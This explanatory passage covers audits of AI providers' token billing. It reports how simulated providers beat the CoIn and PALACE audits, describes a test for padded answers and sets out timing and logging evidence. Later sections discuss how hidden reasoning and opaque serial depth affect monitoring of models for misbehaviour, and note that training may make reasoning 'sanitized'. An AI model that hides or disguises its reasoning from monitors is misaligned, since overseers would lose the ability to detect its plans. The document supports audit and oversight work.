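Both audits assume that a dishonest provider would not try very hard to beat them. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Token Inflation*. Against CoIn, their simulated provider raised its reported counts by 1,469% on average without detection, which would turn a $100 charge into about $1,569. Against PALACE, it raised the estimate by 247% on average when it could tamper with the training data, and by up to 30% when it could only change the style of the answers.

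These attacks work because the same question and answer can come with reasoning of very different lengths. A model might reach the answer "12" in 200 tokens, or in 2,000 after several false starts, and an auditor who sees only the question and answer has to accept either count. Suppose PALACE estimates 1,000 tokens and the auditor accepts any report within a third of that estimate. A provider that used 700 tokens could report 1,300, nearly double, and pass.

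CoIn gives an auditor more to examine, but the provider still chooses what to commit to. CoIn's hash tree proves that the provider fixed a particular text in advance, but not that the model wrote that text while answering the question. Hoque and colleagues call this a proxy gap. The auditor wants to know how many tokens the model generated, but can only check something related, such as whether the text is relevant. They also describe a "trust paradox", in which the auditor relies on evidence from the company with the strongest motive to falsify it.

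Showing customers the full reasoning would not let them fully verify the token count, because the same text can be divided into different numbers of tokens. Hoque and colleagues also tested a statistical audit for visible reasoning that combined evidence from many reports. The provider in their test still overcharged by 50.85% in total by making errors in some reports offset errors in others.

The largest figure, 1,469%, may not apply to a request with tens of thousands of hidden tokens, because the CoIn tests used reasoning of roughly 500 to 1,800 tokens and inflation was generally greater for the shorter examples. The provider could also check its reports against the auditor's scoring model before submitting them. When the auditor chose a new scoring model after the provider had committed, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. These audits would probably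 not catch a major model developer that tried to inflate its token counts, though none of this work shows that one has done so.

### Testing for padded answers

A provider can also overcharge by secretly making the model write more, even if it reports every token accurately. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, studied this for visible answers. On four open models, each of five methods made answers to multiple-choice questions at least ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. A customer might simply think such an answer was thorough.

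When the researchers combined methods of lengthening a model's output in pairs, the second method added less than it did alone in 19 of 20 comparisons. A model stops writing when it produces a special end marker. The first method already makes that marker much less likely, so the second has little left to change.

Their audit uses this effect. The auditor sends 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer, for a total of 40 calls. If L₀ is the length of the ordinary answer and L₁ the length of the other, the relative increase is

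R = (L₁ − L₀) / (L₀ + 1)

A question scores two points if the second answer is no longer than the first, one point if it is longer but R is at most 0.6, and zero otherwise. A question whose answer grows from 200 tokens to 500 scores zero, and one whose answer grows from 900 to 1,000 scores one. The auditor adds up the three highest scores and flags the service if the total is at least three.

In tests, Chen and colleagues varied the share of requests that the provider lengthened, from 0% to 100%. The audit raised an alarm 85.1% of the time, averaged over that range. For honest services, it raised a false alarm less than 2% of the time on average, although the rate reached 7.3% for one model given a harmless instruction to be helpful.

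Chen and colleagues then tested 15 commercial services that offered OpenAI models and flagged seven. If the false alarm rate were below 2%, honest services would almost never produce seven flags. But six of the seven scored three, the minimum for a flag, and all four services that offered the old GPT-4o mini scored zero. The flagged services all offered newer models, for which Chen and colleagues report no measurements from OpenAI's own API. Some newer models may respond less to a request for length. However, services that advertised the same model sometimes got different results, including scores of three and zero for GPT-5.6 Luna, though with only 20 questions these differences could be due to chance.

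The audit also assumes that customers can see all the output they pay for, so it doesn't cover hidden reasoning. A provider could lengthen hidden reasoning in much the same way, for example by secretly telling the model to think in as many steps as possible, which Sun and colleagues mention. The extra tokens would be genuine, so any accurate count would include them.

### Timing as a reason to look closer

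Response time has one advantage over the evidence behind PALACE and CoIn because the customer measures it. The relay experiments showed that the provider can influence the delay, but it can't simply report a different number.

None of the three audits that Hoque and colleagues defeated checks response time. Doing so would have made the largest overcharges harder to hide. If a service generated 1,000 hidden tokens in 20 seconds, a bill inflated by 1,469% would list 15,690. Producing that many in 20 seconds would require about 785 tokens a second, slightly faster than the Ultrafast mode that OpenAI advertises. To appear to run at an ordinary 50 tokens a second, the service would have to delay the answer by nearly five minutes, and customers would complain. An overcharge of 50%, however, would imply only 75 tokens a second, which is unremarkable.

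Sun and colleagues also suggest timing as one clue to whether a service used a tool it charged for. An answer that begins almost immediately is hard to reconcile with a long list of web searches, though a slow answer is much weaker evidence that the searches took place.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who must cooperate | How a seller could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Whether the service had enough time for the reported work | Nobody | Add delay or use faster hardware |
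| Reported token count | What the company says it generated | The provider | Report a false number |
| PALACE | Whether the count is plausible for the answer | The provider, which supplies training data | Stay within the plausible range, or shift the estimate |
| CoIn | That the provider fixed its hidden tokens in advance and they seem relevant | The provider, on every request | Commit to text that the model never generated |
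| Single-probe audit | Whether something may already be lengthening visible answers | Nobody | Recognise the test questions and answer them normally |

People who defend outside tests value the two rows marked "nobody" because a customer can run such a test without permission, and the company can't choose which requests to open to inspection. These tests also work on relays, which are unlikely to volunteer for anything like CoIn.

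Critics reasonably worry about false accusations. Chen and colleagues compared their audit with an existing one that checks a service against a trusted copy of the model. When they gave one honest service the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", the older audit's false alarm rate rose from about 5% to 97%. A customer could not have known about that instruction. Response time can vary for an even wider range of innocent reasons, including a busy server. Sun and colleagues list a low rate of false alarms among their principles for any audit. Chen and colleagues kept their 15 services anonymous and asked others to replicate such results before naming anyone.

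The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on what they plan to do with it. An implausible delay is a good reason to repeat a request, compare the usage record or ask the provider for an explanation. A customer might reasonably switch relays after a few unexplained results, since an honest relay would lose only one customer if the suspicion is wrong. A public accusation of fraud could ruin the relay, and none of the tests in the table is reliable enough to support such an accusation on its own.

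### Records from inside the company

An auditor with access to a log of each request could answer most of the questions that timing alone leaves unanswered. The log could show which model handled the request and when each tool call began and ended, as well as the queue and generation times that some providers already report.

Sun and colleagues propose that providers turn their internal records into commitments as they work, so that an independent auditor can check them later. A signed record would stop a company from changing its account after a complaint and would give the customer something to hold it to. However, the provider would still write the log, and could sign a false entry.

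Secure hardware would provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment runs a program in an isolated part of a computer and can prove to outsiders which program it ran. Hoque and colleagues suggest using one to count tokens and sign a receipt for each request. This would settle disputes about how to divide visible text into tokens. But a provider could feed made-up reasoning into the counter and get a valid receipt for it, so the protected hardware would have to run the model too, or the provider would have to supply a mathematical proof of the computation. Sun and colleagues put the slowdown from modern secure hardware at under 3%, but Hoque and colleagues are less confident and regard the overhead at scale as an open problem. Customers would also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

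Companies have real reasons to resist disclosing raw reasoning. It helps competitors copy a model, and it may expose private information about users, as Hoque and colleagues point out. Even partial disclosure can reveal what the hidden reasoning said. The CoIn researchers tried to reconstruct it from the embeddings and tokens that an audit revealed, and they recovered much of its meaning but little of its wording.

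There is also a safety argument for keeping reasoning private. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declines to recommend that developers publish it, because public scrutiny might push them to "sanitize" what their models write. Training a model to make its reasoning look good would make that reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

These arguments against publishing the text are much weaker when applied to telling a customer how long a request spent in a queue or which model answered it. An auditor bound to confidentiality could also see more than the public does. Detailed logs of tool calls are a harder case, since they could reveal how a company has designed its agents.

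### Computation that leaves no text

Token counts and tool logs would miss reasoning a model does without writing anything. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to disclose opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps a model can carry out between one piece of readable text and the next.

Building on earlier work at Google DeepMind, Redwood Research breaks the computation into simple operations on two numbers and counts the longest chain. For a standard model, the result is roughly

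depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17)

where d is the width of the model's internal representation, n is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running all the layers twice would double that to 10,320. A model that passed its internal state along for 1,000 steps without going through text would reach about five million. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, so a disclosed figure could distinguish a modest change in design from a radical one.

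The depth figure describes what a model's design allows, not what the model did on a particular request, so it could not explain one slow answer. It also treats written reasoning as readable even if training has made it unintelligible. Redwood Research acknowledges that the figure overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which performs many sequential steps that involve very little computation. A company can calculate the figure before training a model, but nobody outside the company can recover it from response times.

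Redwood Research wants third parties to verify the figures that developers report. The verifiers would not need to see a model's design, because employee interviews and a way for staff to report false statements to them might be enough. The reports would also cover unreleased models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. The proposal came out on 10 September 2026, shortly after OpenAI's chief scientist said that GPT-6 Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Under such a scheme, someone outside OpenAI would have checked that statement, and readers would have known how OpenAI measured depth.

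### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. It lets the companies set their own safety controls, subject to internal and independent external reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). In December, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

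The published commitments don't specify what the auditors will see. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the auditors' job is to "monitor model safety". The controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models and keep them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The report doesn't mention access to hidden reasoning, access to records of individual requests, or checks on bills.

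A serious auditor would probably ask to read a model's hidden reasoning, since that is one of the main ways to notice that the model is planning something it shouldn't. A safety audit would also naturally cover opaque serial depth, because it affects how much of a model's planning anyone can read. The company and its auditor seem to decide whether the company provides either one and whether the public learns the result.

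Token counts are further from the auditors' stated task, so the auditors are unlikely to help a customer with a suspicious bill. The accord also does not cover the relays, where researchers have found the strongest signs of downgraded effort and substituted models. Outside tests remain the main protection for those customers.
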